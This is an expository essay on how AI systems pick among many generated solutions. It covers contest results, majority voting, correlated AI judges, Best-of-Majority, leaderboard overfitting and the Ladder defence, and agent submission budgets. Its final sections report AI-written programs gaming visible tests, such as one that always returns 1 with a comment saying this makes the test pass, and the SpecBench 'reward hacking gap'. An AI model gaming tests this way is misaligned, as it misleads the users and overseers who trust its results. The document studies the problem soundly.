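OpenAI entered IOI 2025 with general-purpose models and a much simpler setup than the year before. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, another model and a basic heuristic chose which programs to submit. The system scored 533.29, placing it sixth among the human contestants and 87 points above GenCluster. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggested that a year later the model alone might outperform any selection system the team could build around it.

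A month later, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, where the best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying there was "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". The system's first submission was correct on 11 problems, and its ninth was correct on the hardest. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems in the same contest, enough for second place among the university teams.

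OpenAI still used a selector. GPT-5 and an experimental model both generated solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The models could also compile and run their programs before submitting. OpenAI had replaced its hand-written rules for clustering and ranking with a model that was good enough to make the choice. The company hasn't said how many candidates the models generated, so outsiders can't tell how hard that choice was.

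The 2026 results support the same conclusion for most problems. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest for elite programmers, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in an exhibition match and scored 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev described it as a model with a small harness for using more computation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. But after two hours and several attempts, the system still had not solved two unusually hard problems. It needed about three hours for one and longer for the other.

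One would expect this from the odds. If half of a model's programs for a problem are correct, ten random picks succeed 99.9% of the time, and a better selector can add almost nothing. If one program in a thousand is correct, ten random picks succeed 1% of the time, and better selection could raise that rate up to a hundredfold. A stronger model moves many problems from the second case to the first. Selection still matters on the problems that remain difficult, and there are many more of those for people using weaker models.

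Ficek and colleagues combined simple and elaborate selection in one run of the NVIDIA system that outscored every human at IOI 2026. The first four rounds used the simple method described earlier, submitting ten dissimilar programs out of 200. This method favors programs that look complete but does little to identify which are correct. After each round, the system showed the model the resulting scores. For the last round, the team increased the number of candidates to 1,000 and borrowed from GenCluster. The system ran the candidates on 100 generated inputs, and the model wrote a script to score them against the rules of each subtask. The system then submitted the ten with the highest scores.

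The team clearly thought that having many candidates was worth making each one weaker on average. They compressed the model to run 3.7 times as fast, which lowered its average score on IOI 2025 with a single program per problem from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points. The live run used 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors at its peak.

After the contest, they ran the system five more times with the simple selection in every round. These runs averaged 521.7 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live run, which used the elaborate selection in its last round, scored 535.4. That is about 14 points above the average of the simple runs but well within their range, so the extra selection may have helped a little or not at all.

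But the success of the simple runs depended on feedback as well as the strength of the model. On IOI 2025, an earlier version of the model scored 505 when the researchers generated 200 programs and counted the best result on every subtask. Simple selection scored only 343.9 in its first round, with ten submissions, but reached 502.0 after five rounds and 50 submissions. The system closed nearly all of the gap by learning from the scores of its earlier submissions and writing new programs in response, which goes beyond choosing among existing candidates.

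## Whether agreement among candidates marks the right answer

AlphaCode's rule of submitting from the largest clusters first makes sense if correct candidates agree while wrong ones fail in many different ways. Correct answers of any kind should then form the largest group even when most candidates are wrong, so a system can choose well by counting matching answers, without tests or a judge.

For questions with a short final answer, the usual method is *majority voting*, also called self-consistency. The system samples many solutions and submits the most common final answer, even if it has less than half of the votes. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) traces the justification to Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, if voters choosing between two options are each right more than half the time and err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

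### The condition that voting needs

The correct answer wins a vote if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, so when there are many possible answers, it can win with less than half the votes. Suppose a generator gives the correct answer 5% of the time and spreads the other 95% evenly over 95 wrong answers. Among 1,000 samples, the correct answer gets about 50 votes and each wrong one about 10, so voting almost always selects the correct answer.

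Now suppose 60% of the samples give the same tempting wrong answer, 5% still give the correct one, and the rest are split among 35 other wrong answers. In 1,000 samples, the tempting error gets about 600 votes and the correct answer about 50, so voting almost always fails. Drawing more samples makes the result worse. A single sample is right 5% of the time, and a vote among three is right 3.4% of the time if ties are broken at random. A vote among a hundred is practically never right, although those samples include a correct answer 99.4% of the time.

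A second submission would solve this task, because the correct answer is the second most common. With enough samples, submitting the k most common answers succeeds exactly when fewer than k wrong answers are more common than the correct one.

Voting needs many samples when the correct answer is only slightly more common than a wrong one. If the correct answer appears in 30% of samples and the most common wrong answer in 25%, a vote among 16 samples puts the correct answer ahead of the wrong one only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 95% requires about 600 samples.

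### How often the condition holds

Iyengar reports that voting levels off near 43% on the 128 mathematics problems that Brown and colleagues gave to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while coverage reaches 98%. This implies that on about 55% of the problems, the model found the correct answer but gave some wrong answer more often. Voting stops improving at around 100 samples. As Brown and colleagues explain, a rare correct answer doesn't change which answer is most common.

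Most of these rare correct answers come from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school arithmetic problems and found it sound in more than 90% of cases. On problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 cases, and three of the other four came from a problem whose reference answer was wrong. A better check would therefore have sound reasoning to detect, even on problems the model rarely gets right.

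With stronger models, voting accuracy comes closer to coverage. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 recent contest questions to three open reasoning models and took a vote among 16 answers to each. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer was among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present only 43% of the time, so no selector could have corrected most of these errors without new candidates.

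*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) separated the questions on which voting should work from those on which it might not. A small model answered each question 32 times. The questions came from GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver writes an arithmetic expression using four given numbers to reach a target. The table covers questions that received both correct and wrong answers.

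| How the system chose its answer | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| *Most samples correct:* majority vote | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| *Most samples correct:* trained verifier | 99.5% | 92.7% |
| *Most samples wrong:* random pick | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| *Most samples wrong:* majority vote | 38.8% | 19.3% |
| *Most samples wrong:* trained verifier | 92.9% | 38.3% |

When most samples were wrong, voting still did twice as well as a random pick on Countdown, probably because the wrong expressions were scattered. On GSM8K it did no better than a random pick, which suggests that the model repeated the same mistakes across samples. The verifier is a second model that Korman trained to reconstruct the reasoning from the question and the answer. It scores a candidate by how probable it finds the candidate's reasoning. On GSM8K, it beat voting where most samples were wrong but lost almost as much elsewhere,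 so it was right 76.5% of the time overall, compared with 75.4% for voting. Anyone can check a Countdown answer by doing the arithmetic, so the large gain on Countdown has little practical use.

Agreement is the weakest evidence of correctness on multiple-choice questions, where wrong answers are spread over only a few options. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers from two small models to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting was less likely than a single sample to give the correct answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Most of this follows from the models' low accuracy, because when a model's most common answer is wrong, voting removes the chance of getting the right one by luck. Average accuracy still rose by three to four points, because these losses were usually small and some of the gains on other questions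 were very large.

Strong agreement was poor evidence of correctness. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the vote was right only 52.5% of the time for the better model and 28.6% for the other. Bahuguna also tried a rule that accepted an answer as soon as six of the first eight samples agreed on it, and otherwise voted among 64. This saved about a third of the samples and changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Early agreement showed that more sampling was unlikely to change the answer, but not whether the answer was right.

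For programs, agreement ought to be stronger evidence, because two wrong programs land in the same cluster only if their outputs match on every test input. But in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that error patterns in wrong programs were tightly clustered when language models wrote the programs and widely dispersed when people did. The assumption that there are many ways to be wrong may therefore fit a crowd of human contestants better than a thousand samples from one model. This would help explain why GenCluster did no better than chance when it submitted the largest clusters first.

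A different kind of evidence can correct a wrong vote. Ma and Zhang had the same models write eight programs to calculate each answer, and replaced the vote if at least six programs agreed on a different answer. This corrected 2.6% of all votes and made no correct vote wrong. Applying the same rule to eight more ordinary solutions rarely changed the vote. Solutions from a more accurate model corrected more votes, but no combination of two models clearly beat using the more accurate one alone.

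### When the voters are AI judges

A system can also have several AI judges vote on each candidate. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and found that a third of them had been accepted by at least six of eight judges. A single judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently and every wrong answer had been equally convincing, only about 15% would have been accepted by six or more.

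*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even clearer case. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. A standard formula converts the correlation between judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. If m judges have errors with an average correlation ρ, they are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. As the number of judges m grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are equivalent to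 about ten independent voters.

Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate judges they tested, even across providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with a different kind of automated judge. Judges can also share errors with the generator. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own provider or family.

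*Odds Law* also proves that, as the number of judges grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the share of cases on which each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. The proof assumes that the judges err independently once everything they have in common about a case, such as a misleading problem statement, is held fixed.

For example, suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the cases and 30% of the time on the rest, which is 78% overall. If their errors were fully independent, nine such judges would reach 97%. Because they share a weakness on the hard cases, they reach only 82%, and adding more judges lowers this towards 80% because a larger panel is more likely to be wrong on those cases.

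### When asking more judges lowers precision

Iyengar gives the exact condition under which extra judges do harm. Let t₁ and f₁ be one judge's chances of accepting a correct and a wrong candidate, and t_m and f_m the same chances for a majority of m judges. The precision ceiling depends on the judges only through the ratio of f to t, so for a given task a majority of m lowers the ceiling exactly when

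f_m / f₁ > t_m / t₁

In other words, wrong acceptances must grow by a larger factor than right ones. It isn't enough for wrong acceptances to grow.

Iyengar shows this with two made-up cases. In both, 40% of candidates are correct. Of the wrong candidates, 60% are plausible enough to fool a judge 75% of the time, and the rest fool a judge 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong candidates, and a very large panel accepts 60% because it accepts every plausible one.

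| Correct candidates | Accepted by one judge | Accepted by a large panel | Ceiling, one judge | Ceiling, large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% convince every judge, 10% convince none | 90% | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Each convinces 60% of judges | 60% | 100% | 46% | 53% |

The panel accepts the same extra wrong candidates in both cases. In the first, it accepts no additional correct ones, but in the second, it accepts enough additional correct ones to outweigh the wrong ones.

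With real judges, the condition held on one benchmark and failed on the other. Iyengar compared one judge, picked at random from the eight, with the majority vote of nine such picks. On MATH-500, the majority accepted 1.052 times as many wrong answers and 1.026 times as many correct ones. It lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but only slightly, and the share of problems solved changed by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, and with 64 candidates the share of questions solved rose by 4.8 points. A developer would have to measure both factors on tasks with known answers to know whether a panel is worth the extra judge calls.

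### Best-of-Majority

Voting ignores how good an answer looks, and best-of-N ignores how often it appears. Best-of-Majority, the strategy that Di and colleagues propose, uses both:

1. Generate N candidates and group those with the same answer.
2. Calculate each answer's frequency, meaning its share of the N candidates.
3. Drop every answer whose frequency is below a threshold α.
4. Score the remaining answers with a reward model and submit the k with the highest scores, or all of them if no more than k remain.

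The frequencies limit how much the reward model's errors can affect the system. A reward model learns from examples, so it's more likely to be badly wrong about unusual answers.

Di and colleagues analyse the strategy's regret, the expected gap in quality between the best possible answer and the best one submitted. They assume that every answer has a true quality between 0 and 1 and that exactly one answer, the correct one, has quality 1. Besides N and k, their results use three quantities:

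- The *reward error* ε² is the average squared difference between the score and the true quality, over answers drawn from the generator.
- ε_opt is the size of the scoring error on the correct answer alone.
- The *coverage coefficient* C\* is 1 divided by the probability that the generator gives the correct answer. If that probability is 5%, C\* is 20.

Their results describe the worst case and leave out constant factors:

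| Strategy | Regret in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | at least a constant, however large N is |
| Best-of-N | at least the smaller of 1 and √(Nε²/k) |
| Best-of-Majority | at most ε_opt + √(C\*ε²/k) |
| Any strategy | at least ε_opt + √(C\*ε²/k) |

Voting can fail by a constant amount even when a perfect reward model weights the votes. In the proof, k mediocre answers are each so much more common than the correct one that they fill all k submissions. Best-of-N can get worse in proportion to the square root of N/k when N is at least C\*. With fewer than C\* candidates, it may never draw the correct answer.

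Best-of-Majority's worst case is within a constant factor of the best that any strategy can achieve. To prove the limit on all strategies, Di and colleagues imagine 2k equally common answers with equal scores, only one of which is correct. Whichever k a system submits, it misses the correct one in at least half of the possible arrangements.

### A numerical example

Suppose the correct answer makes up 5% of samples, its score is accurate, and ε² is 0.0004. A worthless answer with a perfect score has a squared error of 1, so such answers can make up at most 0.04% of samples. A hundred candidates will probably contain none. Ten thousand could contain about four, and if all four differ, they can take the first four places in a best-of-N ranking. Di and colleagues set the frequency threshold at 3/(4C\*), which is 3.75% here. This removes the worthless answers and almost always keeps the correct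 one.

With the constants omitted, the formulas give these values. They are useful for comparing strategies but are not predictions of regret.

| Strategy | One submission | Ten submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, 100 candidates | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Best-of-N, 1,000 candidates | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Best-of-N, 10,000 candidates | 1 | 0.63 |
| Best-of-Majority, 10,000 candidates | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Going from one submission to ten divides Best-of-Majority's value by about three, and halving it takes four times as many submissions.

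The guarantee has two practical weaknesses. The threshold depends on how common the correct answer is, which the system doesn't know. The example also assumes a very accurate reward model. If a check accepted about half of all wrong answers, as a single judge did on MATH-500, ε² would be about 0.5. Best-of-Majority's value would then be 1 even with ten submissions, so the result would guarantee nothing.

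### What a frequency threshold discards

Di and colleagues tested the strategy with Qwen3-4B as the generator and a reward model trained for mathematics. The table shows the share of problems solved on AIME24, a set of 30 contest problems, with 500 candidates per problem.

| Selection rule | 1 submission | 3 submissions | 10 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N (no threshold) | 53.3% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
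| Threshold 0.3% | 56.7% | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| Threshold 0.5% | 53.3% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Threshold 1.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Majority voting | 36.7% | 46.7% | 60.0% |

With 500 candidates, a threshold of 0.3% removes only answers that appear once, and with three submissions it solved two more problems. A threshold of 1.5% requires an answer to appear at least eight times, and with ten submissions it solved four fewer problems than best-of-N. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

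Results on the larger sets are similar. On GSM8K, a 1.5% threshold raised success from 83.6% to 86.2% with one submission but lowered it from 93.3% to 91.2% with ten. On MATH-500, it added 3.8 points with one submission and made almost no difference with ten. On AIME24, Di and colleagues found that best-of-N tended to get worse as the number of candidates, N, rose from 100 to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority held steady from 200 upwards.

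A threshold helps most when few submissions are allowed. With ten, the correct answer can make the shortlist even if several flukes rank above it, unless the threshold removes it first.

On hard tasks, the correct answer is rare. In the earlier example, one candidate in 10,000 is correct, so a system that draws 100,000 candidates gets about ten correct ones, a frequency of 0.01%. Every threshold in the table would remove them. Di and colleagues' formula would set the threshold at 0.0075%, but their guarantee would then require about three million candidates for ten submissions, with the same ε² as before. Even then, the guarantee's value would be 0.63, compared with 0.03 when the correct answer makes up 5% of samples. A threshold low enough to keep such rare answers also admits many more flukes, so the system again depends on the accuracy of its check.

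Part of the loss is avoidable. With the 1.5% threshold on AIME24, the success rate was 60% with two submissions and didn't rise with more, probably because few other answers passed the threshold. Best-of-Majority leaves the spare submissions unused. If wrong submissions carry no penalty, it could use them for the highest-scoring answers it had dropped, which can't reduce its chance of success. It could also reserve a few submissions from the start for rare answers with very high scores, but it would then have fewer left for common ones. Di and colleagues tested neither variation.

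## Whether learning from earlier submissions undoes the protection

NVIDIA's system improved its IOI results by using the scores of its earlier programs to write new ones. Contests reward this, but it casts doubt on the argument for small submission budgets, which assumes that the hidden tests don't influence what the system submits. A system that learns from each reply might fit its programs to those tests instead of to the problem, and ten submissions could then cause as much overfitting as thousands made without feedback. Whether this can happen depends mostly on how much the grader reveals in each reply.

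### Why pass-or-fail replies leak little

Suppose a system submits one program at a time, learns only whether it passed, and stops at the first pass. It reaches its fourth try only if the first three fail. If we fix its random choices, we could run it before the contest, answer "fail" every time, and write down all k programs it would submit. In the real contest, it submits the programs on that list in order until one passes.

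In the earlier example with groups A, B and C, a failure by A raises the chance that B is right from 25% to about 42%, but the system was going to submit B second anyway.

Because the list doesn't depend on the hidden tests, the chance of any false pass is still at most k times the chance for a single wrong program. For example, suppose the hidden tests are 200 random inputs. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes them all with probability 0.95^200, or about one in 28,500. Ten such programs have at most a 0.035% chance of producing a false pass, whether the system writes them all at once or one after another.

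The argument fails if the replies contain more than pass or fail. If the server also reports whether a program was wrong, too slow or crashed, there are three kinds of failure, so the nine failures before the tenth try can form 3^9 = 19,683 sequences. The argument also doesn't cover a grader with a systematic gap, such as one that never tests empty inputs, because an incorrect program can pass on the first submission. A system that works on many tasks could also learn about such gaps from its results on earlier tasks, even if each task has its own tests.

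### How scores multiply the possible histories

When the reply is a number, the system can respond differently to each value. Hardt and Recht (2021) represent this as a tree in their machine learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. The first submission is the root, and each possible reply leads to the submission the system would make next. The tree depends on how the system reacts but not on the hidden tests, so a bound that covers every submission in the tree also covers the ones the system actually makes.

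The difficulty is the size of the tree. If the grader reports how many of n test items a submission gets right, there are n + 1 possible replies, and (n + 1)^(k−1) histories can lead to the k-th try. Suppose the tree contains M possible submissions in total and the test items are independent random draws. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured score in the tree is within

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

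of the true score. The table gives this margin of error in percentage points for 5,000 test items and δ = 5%.

| Submissions | Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | "Better" or "not better" each time | Exact score each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 6.2 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 26 | 92 |

If the grader replies only pass or fail, M is the number of submissions. Only the logarithm of M matters, so making a hundred times as many submissions adds less than a point. If the grader returns exact scores, each submission multiplies M by about 5,000.

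These are worst cases, but *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves that even one "better or worse" reply per round can inflate a score by about √(k/n) if the procedure doesn't stop at the first pass. The protection in the first column therefore comes from both stopping at the first pass and keeping the replies short.

Partial credit falls in between. An Olympiad problem with six independent subtasks allows up to 64 different replies. If it has 200 hidden tests, the margin of error for the share of tests passed is about 32 percentage points after ten submissions, compared with 12 for pass-or-fail replies. Subtask scores also show which part of a problem a program gets wrong, and human contestants use them in the same way. NVIDIA's gains may therefore reflect real improvement, though the mathematics can't rule out that some of the gain came from fitting the tests.

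### Climbing a leaderboard without studying the data

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that reaches this worst case. Their setting is a machine learning competition where everyone can see the test items but not the correct labels. Each team submits a list of predicted labels, and a public leaderboard reports how many are right. If each label is 0 or 1, an attacker can proceed as follows:

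1. Submit many lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit the label that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on the leaderboard's items, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. On new items, the method is still right only half the time.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) uses a slightly stronger version that reverses every label in the low-scoring lists instead of discarding them. On a leaderboard with 1,000 labels, this version raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. The table gives approximate expected scores for this version and for an attacker who keeps the best random list.

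| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% |

With ten submissions, learning from the scores is barely better than luck. It becomes a serious problem only with hundreds of submissions or a much smaller test set.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, limits what a team learns from each submission. It keeps track of the team's best reported score. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the leaderboard reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team can't tell whether the submission was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

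The proof again works by counting histories. With a margin of 5 points, the reported score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions the team makes. A list of when the improvements came and what the new scores were is enough to describe a whole history. The logarithm of the number of histories therefore grows with the logarithm of k, whereas with exact scores it grows in proportion to k.

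For k submissions and n labels, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the Ladder's best reported score is at most about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), up to a constant factor. They also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log(k)/n). With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 labels, reporting exact scores allows an error of up to 68 points at 95% confidence, and the Ladder's counting argument reduces this to about 16 points with the best choice of margin. The Ladder did much better than its guarantee in their simulated attack on 4,000 labels, where its error was no larger than one would expect from the luckiest of k random lists.

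Organizers may not know what margin to choose, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically, requiring an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference between two submissions. Zheng found an attack that starts with equal numbers of 0s and 1s and switches the positions of one 0 and one 1 in each new submission. The standard error is tiny when two submissions are nearly identical, so even two extra correct labels count as an improvement, and the attacker can keep every swap that helps. A fixed margin of a few points would hide these small gains.

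The Ladder is also weak when one team has many accounts. The version that tracks each team separately assumes that no team has more than one. Zheng proves a bound on the error that grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so eight accounts double the bound. A team that opens a new account for every submission gets an exact score each time (up to rounding), and the Ladder gives no protection. Blum and Hardt suggest an alternative that tracks each rank on the leaderboard instead of each team, and it doesn't assume one account per team. The same problem would arise if several copies of an AI agent each had their own submission budget but shared their results, so a single budget has to cover all the copies.

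### What happened in real competitions

Real competitors have done far less damage than the worst case allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests. Kaggle divides each test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, while the private part determines the final ranking. If competitors had fitted their models to the public part, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

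Kaggle competitions showed little sign that learning from earlier submissions leads to overfitting on the public test set. In competitions scored by accuracy, any overfitting was typically less than one percentage point, even for the top submissions. The clear exceptions had unusual test sets. One had only 90 public items, another drew all its test data from seven people, and a third didn't divide its data randomly. Small differences between public and private scores were still more common than chance would predict, especially among the best submissions, so there may be some overfitting. Kaggle limits how often teams can submit, and these results might not hold without that limit.

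Hardt and Recht give two reasons why reusing a test set often does little harm. Competitors tend to build similar models that get the same items right, so the tree of possible submissions is much smaller in practice than in theory. Researchers also tend to care only about clear improvements on the previous best, which has much the same effect as the Ladder. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the rankings barely changed, so using it would have put honest competitors at almost no disadvantage.

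Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether AI research agents need detailed scores. Claude agents trained models on eight datasets and learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. They did at least as well as agents that saw the full scores. The short replies also let the researchers give a margin of error for the agents' results. With 5,000 validation items and up to 50 submissions, only one history of replies can lead to the first reported improvement, because the first model always counts as an improvement. About 14 million histories can lead to the seventh, so the margin of error grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

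The same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them direct access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation result no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation results were more than 10% better than their results on held-out data.

Gallego found a less benign pattern without any such instructions. Language models repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics processors, and a search procedure kept each version that scored better. Of 53 programs that beat the original on the measured settings, 16 failed to beat it by a clear margin on a held-out setting. For two of these, the hardware left no room for improvement, but most of the others were specialized to the measured settings. This was a harsher test than the Kaggle comparison because the models received detailed results for every setting and the held-out settings sometimes differed in kind from the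 measured ones. It also more closely resembles how an agent writes programs against a fixed grader.

### How a budget changes what agents do

A submission limit can also change how an agent works. In *AUTOMARK* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026), AI agents invented watermarks, which are statistical signals in AI-written text that a detector can find later. The agents could test their schemes locally as often as they liked, but could submit only a few to a private grader that used different prompts and secret keys. The grader first checked that a scheme was valid, for example that it didn't flag too much human writing. For valid schemes, it returned overall scores for how well the watermark survived editing and how much it affected the text.

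In one run, the researchers gave an agent based on GPT-6 Astra all 11 submissions at once. It used ten of them in about four hours on a single scheme and its variants. With one submission left, eight later agents built 15 new schemes and tested them locally before submitting anything. All 15 passed the private grader's validity checks when the researchers later ran them through it.

The second run used Claude Opus 5 and split the submission budget among agents. The first agent had four submissions and used them all on one scheme. The grader rejected the first version for false positives and then rejected a modified one. For its third submission, the agent returned to the original design with a more cautious detector, and for its fourth it submitted the same code with a new description. Each later agent had one submission, and the 12 schemes they submitted were all different.

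These two observations don't come from a controlled test. The runs used different models, and in both, new agents took over when the budget changed. A new agent might have tried something new with ten submissions as well. The first agents also had to learn how their local results compared with the private grader's, while later agents could read this in the record.

If scarcity does have this effect, it moves the search from the hidden grader to the visible checks. An agent that tries 15 schemes locally and submits the best one learns little about the private tests, but it is more exposed to the winner's curse in its own checks. Gloaguen and colleagues tested two of the agents' schemes with new prompts and keys, in English and Chinese, and one beat the existing watermarks on almost every measure, so at least some of the gains were real.

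### When scores are scarce and noisy

Learning from a few scores is hard if the scores are unreliable. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a Kaggle contest for coding agents that allows one submission a day. The public leaderboard shows the share of 58 hidden tasks that an agent solves. When people resubmitted the same files, the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks. Nguyen's recount of 29 scores gave 1.56.

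The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 2.2 tasks. An agent that solves two more tasks than another on average will still score lower in about 18% of single comparisons. Nguyen calculates that detecting a two-task difference reliably would take about ten submissions of each agent, or twenty days.

A team that reacts to every daily score will therefore often discard real improvements and keep changes that did nothing. On a leaderboard that shows each team's best result, noise alone would raise the score of an agent submitted ten times by about 2.4 tasks on average. A Ladder with a margin of several tasks would hide most of these lucky gains, but also real improvements of one or two tasks.

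Local tests can provide many more measurements, but they may not measure how well an agent does on the hidden tasks. Nguyen's workstation could compare two agents in three hours, with about a seventh of the variance of comparing two leaderboard scores. But the agents' success rates on the leaderboard were only 22% to 34% of their local rates, so the hidden tasks were probably quite different from the local ones. Nguyen had both local and leaderboard results for two pairs of agents, and the leaderboard reversed the local order both times. Both differences were small enough to be noise, so they don't show which ranking was right.

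### Keeping the hidden scores from the agent

The strictest protection is to return nothing from the hidden grader until the agent has finished. *RSI-PDEbench* (Lu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark where agents write programs to identify and solve differential equations from sampled data. Each experiment has three separate parts, and the agent may make up to 30 validation submissions in each. The replies include the program's numerical errors but not the correct equations. When the agent finishes, the benchmark freezes its program, and a separate evaluator runs it on hidden cases. The researchers also score earlier versions to plot the program's progress, but the agent never sees these scores while it is running.

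The agent can still overfit to the validation cases, but that can't inflate its hidden score. In the benchmark's noise-free setting, the validation pass rate was higher than the hidden pass rate in seven of eight comparisons, by 2.5 to 10 percentage points. Some of this gap may be overfitting, but with only 42 validation cases, a single case accounts for 2.4 points.

The drawback is that the agent, unlike NVIDIA's system at the Olympiad, can't use the hidden results to repair its program. Information can also reach later agents through the people who run the benchmark. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's maintainers looked at results while making design choices, including the rules for using known physical functions, so the paper doesn't treat the current scores as coming from an untouched test set.

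## Whether candidates are written to pass the visible tests

Suppose the task is to find a number's largest divisor other than itself, and the visible tests check only 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. A program can pass these tests and fail the hidden ones for three reasons. It may contain an ordinary mistake that the tests miss, such as returning 1 for 9 instead of 3. It may be badly broken but happen to return 1 for both 3 and 7, and a system that searches through thousands of programs will find some of these accidents. Or the generator may have written it just to pass the tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows a model's answer to this task that always returns 1, with a comment that this makes the test pass.

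The formula for the precision ceiling accounts for mistakes and luck, but it assumes that the candidates aren't written specifically to pass the visible tests. If they are, as in MacDermott's case of training against a test, an acceptance rate measured on other programs is a poor guide to the rate for these candidates.

### How selection multiplies gamed programs

Suppose 1% of a generator's programs solve a task honestly, another 0.5% only game the visible tests, and no others pass. Then a third of the passing programs are gamed. If honest solutions fall to 0.01% on a harder task and gaming stays at 0.5%, about 98% of the passing programs are gamed. The last column gives the chance that ten random picks from a large pool of passing programs include at least one honest solution.

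| Honest solutions | Gamed programs | Share of passing programs that are gamed | Ten submissions succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 83% | 84% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 98% | 18% |

Gaming this rare is easy to miss. Someone who read 100 random programs would have a 61% chance of finding none that were gamed, yet on the hardest task the selector's first submission would be gamed 98% of the time. Adding visible tests may not help much if the generator sees them too.

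Grouping the programs by their outputs gives some protection against programs written to pass the visible tests. Another program from Khalifa and colleagues' paper returns the expected answers for its two visible tests and 0 for everything else. Programs like this give the same output on nearly all new inputs, so they tend to form one cluster, and a system that submits one program per cluster uses only one submission on them.

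### The gap in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between visible and hidden test results on 30 programming tasks. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel. For each task, an agent gets a description, starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, which it uses to revise its program repeatedly. An average of 93 more tests per task stay hidden.

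Each visible test covers a single feature, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check that a query can join two tables, that it can group rows, and that it can filter the groups. A hidden test might use one query that does all three. The description requires such combinations, and the reference program passes both sets of tests.

Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and call the result the "reward hacking gap". It varied in three ways:

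- **Model.** Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, passed more of the hidden ones and so had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some gap.
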